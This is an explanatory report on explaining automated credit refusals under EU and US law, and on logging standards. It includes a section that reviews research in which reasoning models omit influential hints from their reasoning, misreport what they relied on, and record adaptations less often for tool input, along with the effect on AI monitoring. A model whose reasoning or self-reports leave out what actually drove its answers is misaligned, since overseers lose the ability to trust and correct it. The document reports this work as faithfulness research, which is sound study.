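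The safest assumption is that the right to an explanation in Article 86 applies from 2 December 2027, when the postponed rules for the listed uses begin. The right depends on the system being high-risk, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the chapter that the 2026 amendment postponed. Article 86 itself is in a different chapter, so a lawyer could argue that the right applies from August 2026. Even after December 2027, someone scored by an older, unchanged system may not have the right.

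The GDPR may change too. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to reword Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The proposal would also let a company refuse a person's request for their data if the person abuses the right of access for purposes other than data protection. That could hurt an applicant who wants her data mainly to prepare a lawsuit. Neither change takes effect unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt it.

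### The American refusal letter

American lenders must explain a refusal whether a computer or a person made it. Regulation B, as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, requires the lender to send a written notice that either gives specific reasons or tells the applicant she has 60 days to ask for them. Under the CFPB's commentary, the lender must notify her of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application.

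A forum post on BankersOnline, a website for bank staff, quotes the regulation's rule that telling an applicant she failed to reach a qualifying score is insufficient. A lender that wrote only that she scored 530 and needed 550 would therefore break American law.

According to the CFPB's commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The commentary also requires the reasons to match the factors the lender actually scored, even if a factor such as the age of her car seems unrelated to repaying a loan. If she fails at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the score, but if she passes and a loan officer then turns her down, they must come from whatever the officer considered. If unpaid debts on her credit report led to the refusal, the letter must mention the debts, not just the lender's use of the report.

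| What the applicant gets | GDPR, after the Dun & Bradstreet judgment | Regulation B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated ones with serious effects | All refusals of credit |
| Her data | Which data the company used, and a copy on request | The factors that were main reasons |
| The reasons | How the company applied its procedure to her data | Specific main reasons, usually no more than four |
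| What would have changed the result | One acceptable form of explanation | Not required |
| The formula | Only if an authority or court orders it | Not required |

The CFPB once applied these duties explicitly to AI, in two circulars setting out its reading of the law. In the 2022 circular, quoted by ABA Banking Journal (2022), it warned that a lender can't excuse itself by saying its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". The second, released in 2023 and officially published as CFPB (2024), dealt with lenders that tick the nearest reason on a standard form. If an algorithm turns someone down because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" is probably not an adequate reason. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops, it probably has to name the kind of shop instead of writing "purchasing history".

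The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* quotes acting director Russell Vought as writing that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but that the agency should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how consumers' lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

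A report of a replacement circular is probably mistaken. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a trade-press column, describes a "Circular 2026-03" of 5 May 2026 that holds lenders responsible for explaining opaque models. *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, a list by the law firm Morgan Lewis, showed only one circular still active in April 2026, on credit card rewards. The CFPB's *Regulations and policy* page includes a rule of 1 May 2026 among its recent actions but no circular from that month, though the page isn't a complete list. Liput's description closely matches Circular 2022-03, so he may have mistaken that circular for a new one. A lender should not rely on Circular 2026-03 unless the CFPB confirms that it exists.

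The withdrawal left lenders' duties under the statute and Regulation B in place, because the circulars only interpreted them. Lenders still have no exception for models they don't understand. The CFPB amended Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026, but Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists no change to refusal notices.

However, the amendment may make the notices less useful for exposing discrimination, which is one of their purposes. Before July, Regulation B recognised claims against a neutral-looking criterion that harmed one group much more than others without a good business reason. Now, as Cooley explains, a claimant under Regulation B has to show that the lender intended the criterion as a stand-in for something like race or sex. State laws and the Fair Housing Act may still offer more protection.

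The Federal Reserve warns that rent and employment records can act as proxies of this kind in lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). An applicant might receive a letter that accurately gives her employment record as the reason for refusal and still have no federal claim. Outsiders will also find it harder to see patterns in small-business lending, because a second rule in 2026 removed the reasons for refusals from the data lenders must report, according to the CFPB.

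### Do explanations help?

These laws are based on the assumption that an explanation helps a person understand a decision, notice mistakes and contest it. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption, but more often with people who use a model to make decisions, such as loan officers, than with people the decisions are about, such as loan applicants.

Counterfactual explanations, the format the judges preferred, seem to help people understand a system, but they aren't clearly the best format. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), Warren, Keane and Byrne asked 127 volunteers to predict the decisions of a simple AI system. People who saw counterfactuals predicted more accurately than people who saw no explanation, but no more accurately than people who saw a statement of causes. Yet participants found the counterfactuals more satisfying and trusted them more. A company can therefore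 use counterfactuals to please its customers without teaching them more than a statement of causes would. Participants also understood explanations about categories more easily than explanations about quantities, and the lender's rule contains only quantities.

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita, Draws and colleagues showed 267 people an invented loan decision and varied whether it came with an explanation, human oversight and a way to appeal. Explanations made people think that the lender had informed them fairly, while the chance to appeal made them think that the procedure was fair. Human oversight had no detectable effect. This suggests that people don't see an explanation as a substitute for a right of appeal, but the study measured opinions, not whether anyone could win an appeal.

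Explanations expose open discrimination much better than hidden discrimination. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Goyal, Baumler and colleagues had people work with biased models. Explanations helped participants notice bias when the model used a protected characteristic directly, but not when it used a stand-in for one. They also tended to make people agree with the model's biased decisions. Telling participants how the stand-in was related to the protected characteristic helped. An applicant whose refusal letter cites "employment record" isn't told how that relates to a protected characteristic, and few people could supply the statistics themselves.

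For people who use a model's advice, the largest worry is that an explanation makes them accept bad advice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had already found that people who could see a model's inner workings were worse at correcting its large mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had more than 1,500 people judge the tone of reviews or answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further, because people became more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

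In a preregistered experiment with 308 people, explanations from a language model also increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*). People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, because both gave them something to check.

A reader also needs a reason to check an explanation. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze unaided, and people also relied on the AI more carefully when more money was at stake. This suggests that an explanation can help the applicant, who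 has a strong reason to read her letter and already knows her own income. It is less likely to help a loan officer with fifty files to clear, because checking it may take longer than accepting the score.

Explanations can also be designed to teach. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2025), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues ran an experiment with 628 people. Some saw explanations of why the AI's choice was better than the one a person would probably have made. They later made better decisions on their own than people who had seen ordinary explanations.

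Reviews of many experiments give little reason to expect large gains from explanations in general. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Explaining the AI's advice made no significant difference. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) analysed 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explanations and trust. More trust helps only if the system is reliable, and the experiments on over-reliance show that explanations often raise trust in wrong answers too.

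The legal duties can still be useful. Most of the disappointing results concern people who had to judge whether a model's advice was good, but the applicant can also use a refusal letter for the simpler task of checking the lender's data against her own bank statements. The law could help her more by requiring every refusal letter to include the values the lender used as well as the reasons. A regulator could test this by having lenders randomly send letters with or without the values and counting how many wrong refusals are overturned in each group.

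## Can language models and AI agents explain their own actions?

The lender's scoring rule combines three numbers into one score, so an explanation only has to show how much each number counted. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, may receive thousands of words and write hundreds in reply. SHAP could show how much each word of the prompt contributed to any one word of the reply, but a refused applicant doesn't need an explanation of each word in her letter. An AI agent is even harder to explain because it uses a language model to choose a series of actions, such as searching a database or sending an email, and each result affects what it does next.

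Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, put the difference in symbols. A scoring model computes y = f(x), one output from one input. An agent's run is a sequence

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

where *s* is the agent's state, including what it has in memory, *a* is an action and *o* is what came back. A run can fail even though each action looks sensible by itself, for instance because the agent misread a date five steps earlier.

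Unlike a scoring model, a language model can also write its own explanation. Suppose the lender sets up an agent that looks up an applicant's three figures, calculates her score with the formula and sends the letter. Someone who asks about a refusal might then see any of these:

- the agent's answer to "why did you refuse her?", which the model writes afterwards
- its reasoning text, or chain of thought, which the model writes before it answers or acts
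- its execution trace, the sequence of actions and results that the surrounding software recorded

The "why did you do that?" button for Gwendolen robots looked up its answers in the program's own record. A language model asked the same question generates new text, as it does for any prompt, and nothing guarantees that this text matches what caused the behavior it was asked about.

Reasoning text is more promising because it comes before the answer and can influence it. But customers often can't read this text. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models return only summaries of it. Anthropic's models can return the full text, a summary written by a model, or nothing. Its Fable and Mythos models return nothing by default.

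### Slipping a hint into a question

To test whether reasoning text is faithful, researners need to know something that influenced the answer, so they add an influence themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch. The researchers then count how often the reasoning text in these cases mentions the hint.

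In 2023, before companies sold models trained to reason at length, Turpin and colleagues tested whether language models' explanations mention hints that influenced their answers. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the hints included answers attributed to an expert and patterns in the position of the correct answer. The models followed such hints but never mentioned them in their explanations.

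In 2025, Chen and colleagues gave reasoning models six kinds of hint. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and that DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not a reliable sign of completeness.

Young then gave the same kinds of hint to twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download. The rate at which a model's reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across all twelve models, the rate was 35.5% for hints based on an earlier answer and 53.9% for hints based on someone's opinion. Young also cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

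Comparing such percentages across studies is an unreliable way to rank models, because the rate depends on how cases are classified. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, the overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points.

A model can also mention a hint in its reasoning but leave it out of its answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases where one of the twelve models had chosen the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. Young searched the reasoning and the answer for words that indicated the hint, such as "professor". These words appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4% and in neither in 11.8%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which mentioned the hint in its reasoning most often, left it out of its answer in at least 92.5% of cases.

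Word searches miss paraphrases, and they can match words like "pattern" or "source" that appear for unrelated reasons. Some of the models might also have chosen the same wrong answer without any hint.

### Asking current models what they relied on

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, dealt with that last problem by asking each question four more times without the hint. The hints were user suggestions like "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure". A suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer after seeing it but at most once in the four runs without it. It counted as not influential if the model rejected it, or gave the same answer at least three times without it. The researchers left out the cases in between.

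They also told the models to end every answer with a line naming any supplied information that the answer depended on, or "none". A model can get this line wrong by leaving out information that affected its answer or by naming information that didn't. Suppose a loan officer writes, "I'd refuse her. What do you think?" and the model agrees. The lender has a second opinion if the model agreed because the file supports a refusal, but not if it agreed only because of the officer's remark. The line can't help the lender tell these cases apart if the model always names the remark or never does.

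Zhou and colleagues therefore used *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of influential suggestions that the model named and the share of non-influential ones that it left out. GPT-5.5, for example, named 55% of the influential suggestions and left out 77% of the non-influential ones, which gives 0.66. A model would score 0.50 by guessing, by always naming the suggestion or by never naming it.

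| Model | Named influential suggestions | Named non-influential suggestions | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |

GPT-5.5 did best of the eleven leading models in the study. Nine of the eleven named between 1% and 31% of influential suggestions. The user's wrong suggestions influenced only 0.6% to 5.9% of answers to trivia questions and 3.1% to 11.8% of answers to questions about popular misconceptions, but the line at the end gave little help in finding those answers.

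Training can make these statements more accurate. The researchers ran the removal test on answers from four smaller open models, then trained the models on the same answers with a corrected final line. Balanced accuracy for one of them, Qwen3-8B, rose from 0.49 to 0.86. When they instead trained that model to mention the suggestion in its reasoning, balanced accuracy reached 0.74 for the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 for the final answers.

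The improvement was uneven. A version of Qwen3-8B trained only on users' suggestions got worse at reporting its reliance on search results, falling from 0.72 to 0.53. Training on four kinds of information fixed this, but barely improved reporting of reliance on notes in a company's standing instructions to the model, which customers never see. All the questions had short answers, so nobody knows how well the training would work for a ten-page credit assessment. Zhou and colleagues warn that users may take a report of "none" as proof that a model answered from its own knowledge.

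### When the influence is in a document

Agents get much of their information from files and searches rather than from the user's message. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the source matters. In one scenario, the user asks about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and a profile or a set of emails reveals the user's politics. The researchers put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool, such as an email search. They checked whether the answer favored the user's political views and whether the reasoning text recorded a decision to adapt it.

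For all fifteen open-weight models, the reasoning recorded the decision less often when the text came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Reasoning was also less complete when a model had to infer the user's views from raw emails than when it got a summary.

Low rates matter less if a model seldom adapts its answers, so the researchers also calculated

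unrecorded adaptation = share of answers that adapt × (1 − share of those that record it)

If half of a model's answers lean the user's way and the reasoning records this in 60% of them, the lean goes unrecorded in 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4). In every model, this unrecorded share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for text from tools than for text from the user.

Telling the models to attribute information to its source did not reliably solve the problem. It narrowed the gap between tools and messages for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unrecorded adaptation rose for text in the user's message.

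The test was simpler than real agent work because the researchers wrote the single tool call. The two judge models also produced the same overall pattern but different exact rates. Still, the direction was the same in all fifteen models, which is a good reason for a lender not to rely on an agent's reasoning text to learn how the agent used a credit file.

### What a low rate means

If a model's reasoning often omits hints that changed its answers, a reader can't assume that a factor played no part just because the reasoning doesn't mention it. For example, an applicant's age might have affected an agent's decision even if the agent's reasoning never mentions it. This conclusion doesn't depend on the exact percentages in the hint experiments.

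The experiments don't show that models deliberately conceal anything. Gema and colleagues say so about their own results, and they can't say whether the cause is training, reporting habits or the judges' reading of the text. Omitting a hint also doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. A model may set out a correct calculation but leave out the remark that decided a close case.

The rates may not carry over to harder tasks either. A model can copy a professor's answer without working anything out, so it doesn't need the reasoning text. If a task requires many steps, the model may have to write some of them down to get it right, which makes the text more likely to include what affected the answer. An auditor therefore has more reason to trust an agent's reasoning text when checking how it added up forty transactions than when checking whether a customer's tone affected it.

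A high rate can also mislead. GPT-5 mini named most of the influential suggestions, but it also named most of the others. A reasoning step may also be clear and relevant without affecting the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) tested for steps that affected the answers to 100 questions. It found at least one in 58% of responses to the plain questions, but in only 15% when the prompt contained a cue. The sample is small, but the result suggests that when the prompt supplies an answer, the reasoning a model writes may have little effect on the answer it gives.

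Reasoning text also matters for oversight, because one AI agent often monitors another by reading its actions and reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reports, based on its pre-release tests, that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

### Diagnosing failures from the trace

An execution trace avoids some of these problems because much of it comes from outside the model. If the agent requested a credit file and the file came back empty, the trace contains both facts, whatever the model writes about them.

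Chaduvula and colleagues compared traces with feature attribution. They began with a task that suits attribution, sorting job adverts into IT and other work. When they altered the adverts slightly, the ranking of important words hardly changed for a simple classifier, with an average rank correlation of 0.86. The ranking changed more for a small neural network, with an average correlation of 0.61.

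They then collected traces from an agent handling 50 airline customer-service tasks. Another language model, GPT-5, checked each trace for six kinds of fault without being told whether the agent had succeeded. The clearest sign of failure was losing track of the facts, such as which booking the customer wanted to change. GPT-5 found this fault in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Runs with the fault succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it.

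To include attribution in the comparison, the researchers turned the six faults into yes-or-no features, trained a simple model to predict success from them and applied SHAP to that model. SHAP ranked losing track of the facts second, behind departing from the customer's goal. This ranking is useful for deciding what to fix across many runs, but it doesn't identify the step where a particular run went wrong.

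The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the one the study draws. SHAP's input did not include the individual steps, so it could not identify the faulty one. The sample was also small, and the paper lists 28 successes and 22 failures, although its percentages fit 31 and 19. On a second set of 33 web-browsing tasks, the agent succeeded only twice, which is too few to compare successes with failures. A fault that GPT-5 finds also may not have caused the failure, since incorrect tool use was more common in successful runs than in failed ones.

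### Checking each step against the evidence

Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, propose a method for examining single runs in detail. It breaks the agent's goal into separate requirements and checks each one at every step with three yes-or-no questions: whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled, whether the agent's own earlier text supports it, and whether a result from outside the agent supports it. Each of the eight possible combinations of answers has a label.

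The lender's agent might leave this trace:

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the application form | Income: 30,000 euros |
| 2 | Request the credit file | Missed payments: 1; utilisation: blank |
| 3 | Enter 600 + 30 − 40 − 60 in a calculator | 530 |
| 4 | Send a refusal | The letter gives utilisation of 60% as the main reason |

The requirements include finding each of the three figures. After step 2, the agent goes straight to the calculation and treats all three as settled. Income and missed payments get the label "externally grounded", because the form and the credit file contain them. Utilisation is "ungrounded", because nothing before the calculation contains the number 60. If the credit file had contained the utilisation figure and the agent had kept looking for it, the label would have been "missed external evidence".

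The missing utilisation figure decides the case, because the applicant would have passed with any utilisation up to 40%. SHAP would not reveal the problem, since it would still attribute −30 points to utilisation relative to the average applicant, which is correct for the numbers that went into the formula. The letter also describes the calculation accurately, as would an agent that answered "her utilisation was 60%" when asked why it had refused her. A reader has to check step 2 to see that the agent had no source for that figure.

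A figure labelled "ungrounded" can still be correct, and her utilisation might really be 60%. The label can also change misleadingly, because the method counts what an agent types into a tool as the agent's own evidence. After step 3, the same figure could therefore be labelled "self grounded", which the method classes as consistent with the evidence. An auditor should check where a figure first appears instead of relying on its latest label.

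A language model extracts the answers to the three questions and must cite a trace entry for each "yes". Ordinary code then discards citations that don't fit and assigns the labels. A language model turns the resulting report into a short narrative for lay readers.

Vineis and colleagues ran the method on 548 traces of agents answering research questions. For 32 of them, a person worked through the original trace and filled in the same form. On average, the method's reports got 81.6% of the entries entirely right. When the researchers gave the same language model the trace and the form and asked it to complete the report in one go, it averaged 6.1%.

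The size of that difference is partly due to the scoring, which counted an entry as wrong if a single status or citation was incorrect. The researchers also designed the form themselves and used a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The ratings of the finished narratives are easier to interpret. For 22 of the 26 traces, human evaluators rated the method's narrative higher overall than one written directly from the trace, and they rated the two equal for the other four.

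A language model also rated some of the same narratives. It gave a positive overall rating to 83% of those written directly from the trace, while the human evaluators did so for 22%. A lender that uses one model to write explanations and another to approve them could therefore pass many that a careful person would reject.

The study didn't test whether refused applicants, or anyone else without technical training, could use the narratives to find a mistake. All the tasks were questions with fairly definite answers, which are easier to split into requirements than a request such as "negotiate a better price". The method explains only what the software recorded. If the agent in the example had found the 60 in a document that the trace left out, the label would still be "ungrounded".

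Even a complete trace shows only what information an agent had, which may differ from what it used. A Gwendolen program records the belief that satisfied a plan's condition, but a language model keeps no such record. Suppose the credit file also contained the applicant's postcode, and the agent guessed 60% partly because people in her area tend to borrow heavily. The trace would show that the postcode was in the file, but not that it affected the guess.

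An auditor could extend the removal test by running the same application several times with the postcode and several times without it, then comparing the figures the agent fills in. Zhou and colleagues treat such reruns as the standard for judging a model's own statements, although each additional item tested requires more runs. The test is possible only if someone kept the original inputs and the same version of the model.

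## What should a log record?

An auditor can rerun an old application only if the system was already set up to log the necessary data when the applicant applied. A company can rewrite an unclear manual or send an applicant a clearer explanation, but it can't record a value that its software discarded two years ago. The designer of a log therefore has to guess which questions people will ask later.

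### Three purposes and one list of fields

The AI Act gives designers little help with this. The European Commission's *Article 12*, an online copy of the Act's rule on logs, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that are relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations that may make the system a risk or lead to a substantial modification of it
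- helping the provider monitor the system after sale
- helping the deployer monitor the system in operation

For the invented lender, a log line with only 30, 1, 60 and 530 would be poor evidence for these purposes, because they require facts that the formula doesn't use. Someone has to know which version produced each score to notice a modification. The software firm can monitor the rule after sale only if it knows whether the people who passed repaid their loans. The lender's accounts, not the scoring software, will show this years later. The lender needs the size of each loan to check that its staff follow the instructions, because the firm's model card limits the rule to loans of up to 10,000 euros.

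Article 12 doesn't include answering the affected person's questions among the purposes, although many of the same entries would help her.

The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on a station's cameras with a police list. These systems must log at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

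If the police stop the wrong man, an investigator can look at the image that matched, find out which list the system searched and question the officers who confirmed the match. But the log need not contain the image of a wanted man the system missed, because his face produced no match. Investigators could study such misses only if the police kept images of everyone who walked past, which would severely intrude on their privacy. The minimum fields also leave out the software version and how similar two faces had to be to count as a match.

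Article 12 does not specify any fields to log for credit scoring, hiring and the other high-risk uses, so two lenders could log quite different things and each argue that it complied.

### Two drafts that would fill the gap

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems, and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, are meant to provide the missing detail. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical foundation, while the European one connects it to the AI Act and can create a presumption of conformity.

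Neither text was final when Smith wrote in June 2026, so the details of both may still change. The international text had reached the final-draft stage, and the European text was at an earlier stage. StandICT.eu, a site that tracks standards, also lists the international text as a final draft on an undated page, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)*.

The international draft relies on *triggers*, occurrences that cause the system to write an entry. The contents list in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a German edition of an earlier version, sorts them by origin:

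- **Operation:** software errors, inputs with unusual values, possible attacks, and users' requests and their results. If an employee enters the applicant's income as 30,000 instead of 30, the formula gives 30,500, and the unusual input should trigger an entry.
- **Automated monitoring:** unwanted bias, inputs of a kind the system wasn't built for, and drift, which means that the model no longer fits current conditions. A sudden rise in applicants with no missed payments might be a sign of drift.
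- **Human oversight:** interventions by people, such as a loan officer who overrules a refusal.

The draft then separates required from recommended information. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by a German engineering association, summarises what an entry must contain. Much of the required information concerns errors: the error code, its severity, what the system tried next and whom it notified. An entry must also include a time stamp, the component involved and, where privacy allows, the user's identity.

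These details suit failures better than ordinary decisions. When the lender refused the applicant, the software worked as its designers intended, so there was no error to describe. The log would record her case only as the result of a user's request.

As VDE notes, the draft imposes no fixed format. An annex gives a sample data structure, called an information model, but providers don't have to use it. A hospital and a lender can therefore each build a log that suits its work, but an auditor who visits ten lenders may have to learn ten formats. IEEE 7001, by contrast, calls for a standard format from level 3 upward on its scale for investigators.

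The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), ties its general requirements to levels of traceability. It groups the events to log under headings that follow Article 12: hazardous situations and other risks, possible substantial modifications, monitoring after sale, and monitoring by the deployer. According to VDE, the provider is to identify the relevant events through its risk management. The contents list of DIN's edition of the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), also has a clause on "continual reassessment of events to log".

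Suppose the software firm identifies out-of-date credit files as a hazard in its risk assessment, so it makes its system log the date of each file. A year later, the lender notices that many applicants open a new credit card just before they apply, which lowers their utilisation. When the firm reassesses which events to log, it adds the age of each applicant's newest card, but it can't add this to the entries from the first year.

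Starting from the risk assessment is sensible, but a log that records only what it calls for will miss any hazards the assessment overlooked. The best reason to log more is that investigators are most likely to need records of a hazard nobody foresaw.

### A robot's black box and a car's event recorder

Winfield and colleagues proposed an ethical black box, a flight recorder for social robots, with three types of record. One "meta data" record identifies the robot, its manufacturer and the person responsible for it. One "data data" record gives the number of entries in the box and the dates of the oldest and newest. The rest are "robot data" records, which can hold wheel positions, sensor readings, camera images, sound, users' commands, the robot's replies and its decisions.

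In one sample entry from a robot's log, two infrared sensors read 0.23 and 0.15 while the other six read 0.05. The entry also gives the positions of both wheels and decision code 0020, with the reason "obstacle detected". The robot was turning left to avoid something on its right. An investigator can check the reason against the sensor readings instead of taking it on trust.

The draft suggests recording data from the wheels and short-range sensors every two seconds, images every ten seconds, and commands whenever they occur. At those rates, a box with room for 400 entries, as in one of the draft's examples, would fill in about eleven minutes. Once the box is full, each new entry overwrites the oldest, so someone would have to stop the recording or copy the data soon after an accident.

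Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder can't affect what the robot does. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a robot would break this rule if it read its own log to answer its user's questions. A separate program that reads the log and talks to the user might avoid the problem.

The draft's main weakness is that most of its fields are optional. A robot data record must include its size, the date and time, and a checksum (a number computed from the contents that helps reveal changes). It need not include any sensor reading or decision, and each manufacturer chooses its own decision codes. A box could therefore meet the requirements and still be useless to an investigator. This version is a first draft published for comment, and a later one could make more fields compulsory.

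UN Regulation 157 takes a different approach. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car in its lane while a driver remains ready to take over, and has been in force since 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations (2020). The text from UNECE, the UN commission that oversees these vehicle rules, requires a recorder that stores events instead of regular readings. The recorder must write an entry when, among other things:

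- the system switches on or off, or the driver overrides it
- the system asks the driver to take over
- an emergency manoeuvre starts or ends
- the car detects a collision
- the system or the vehicle has a severe failure

Each entry contains the type of event, the reason where the regulation lists one, the date, and the time to within a second. It must also be possible to tell which software version was in the car. The log of an invented crash might look like this:

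| Time | Event | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 12:41:06 | System switched on | – |
| 12:59:31 | Request for the driver to take over | Unplanned event |
| 12:59:38 | Emergency manoeuvre starts | – |
| 12:59:40 | Collision detected | – |

A log entry might show that the system was still driving when the car crashed, about nine seconds after it requested help. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a report on recorders for fully automated vehicles, explain that an entry like this can make the manufacturer liable instead of the person in the car.

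The entries don't record what the unplanned event was, how fast the car was going or what its sensors detected. Even the position is uncertain, because a time stamp may be wrong by a second, and a car at 130 km/h travels 36 metres in that time.

The log records less detail but covers a much longer period. A note in the regulation equates 2,500 time stamps with six months of use, or about 14 a day. The robot's box would record 2,500 entries in little more than an hour.

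Recording events alone is not always enough. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) retells what the International Telecommunication Union calls the Molly problem, in which a self-driving car with nobody inside hits a girl called Molly as she crosses a road alone, and there are no witnesses. A log like the one above would establish that the car was driving itself, but it would record the collision only if the car detected it. To find out whether the car had detected Molly, an investigator would need its sensor data or a list of the objects it had recognised.

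### The lender's full record

Chen and Hynd tested their choice of data by writing accident scenarios and working out why an investigator would need each item. The same exercise works for a loan. The record below covers the lender's refusal of the applicant's loan. For each field, the last column gives a question that might be impossible to answer without it.

| Field | Entry | Question that depends on it |
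|---|---|---|
| Case number | A-20417 | Which letter and which later complaint belong to this score? |
| Time | 3 March 2028, 10:42:07 | Did the lender score her before or after her bank corrected a mistake? |
| Loan requested | 8,000 euros | Did the lender use the rule only for the loans it was designed for? |
| Model version | 2.1 | Which weights did the software use? |
| Inputs and their sources | Income 30 (form); missed payments 1 (credit file); utilisation 60 (credit file) | Were the facts right, and if not, where did the mistake come from? |
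| Score | 530 | Did the software do the sum correctly? |
| Pass mark | 550 | Did the lender hold her to the same standard as everyone else that day? |
| Explanation sent | Full text of the letter | Did the letter match the calculation? |
| Human action | Officer 14 opened the case at 10:44:10 and confirmed the refusal at 10:44:14 | Did a person really consider the case? |

The two times in the last row matter because several laws treat a decision differently if a human took a real part in it. Four seconds don't prove that the officer ignored the file, but fifty such confirmations in a row would be hard to explain. If the log contained only "confirmed by officer 14", the lender could describe each one as a careful review.

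A log should record even those fields that an auditor can sometimes work out from the others, such as the version of the rule. Version 2.2, with its larger deduction for a missed payment, would have given the applicant 520, so an auditor could infer from her score of 530 that version 2.1 was used. But the man with an income of 20,000 euros, no missed payments and 90% utilisation scores 530 under both versions. If version 2.2 later turned out to have a fault, nobody could tell from a log without the version whether his case needed another look.

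The score is also worth recording, even though anyone with the version and the inputs can calculate it. Suppose a programming error made the software deduct the missed payment twice, so that it gave her 600 + 30 − 80 − 60 = 490. An auditor who redoes the sum will get 530, but will find the fault only if the log contains the 490. A field that duplicates other information is often worth keeping because it allows this kind of check.

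If the bank later removes the missed payment, the lender should keep the first record and add a second with the same case number and the new score of 570. Overwriting the first record would make it look as if the lender had refused someone with a passing score.

### What to add for an AI agent

An agent that looks up the figures, calculates the score and writes the letter needs all these fields and several more. The lender's agent used 60% for utilisation although the credit file had left it blank, and the final score gives no hint of that. These additional records would help someone find out what happened:

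| Record | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Version 7 of the lender's instructions, including "never estimate a missing figure" | Whether the agent broke an instruction or nobody had given it one |
| Model and settings | The model requested, the model that answered, and the settings | Whether a different model or setting could account for the behaviour |
| Tool calls and results | Credit file requested; utilisation blank | Whether the agent had a source for the 60 |
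| Permissions | May read credit files and send letters | Whether the agent exceeded its powers or the lender had given it too many |
| Approvals | An officer approved the letter without seeing the credit file | What the officer knew at the time |
| Links to other agents | An identifier shared with a credit agency's agent | How another company arrived at a figure |

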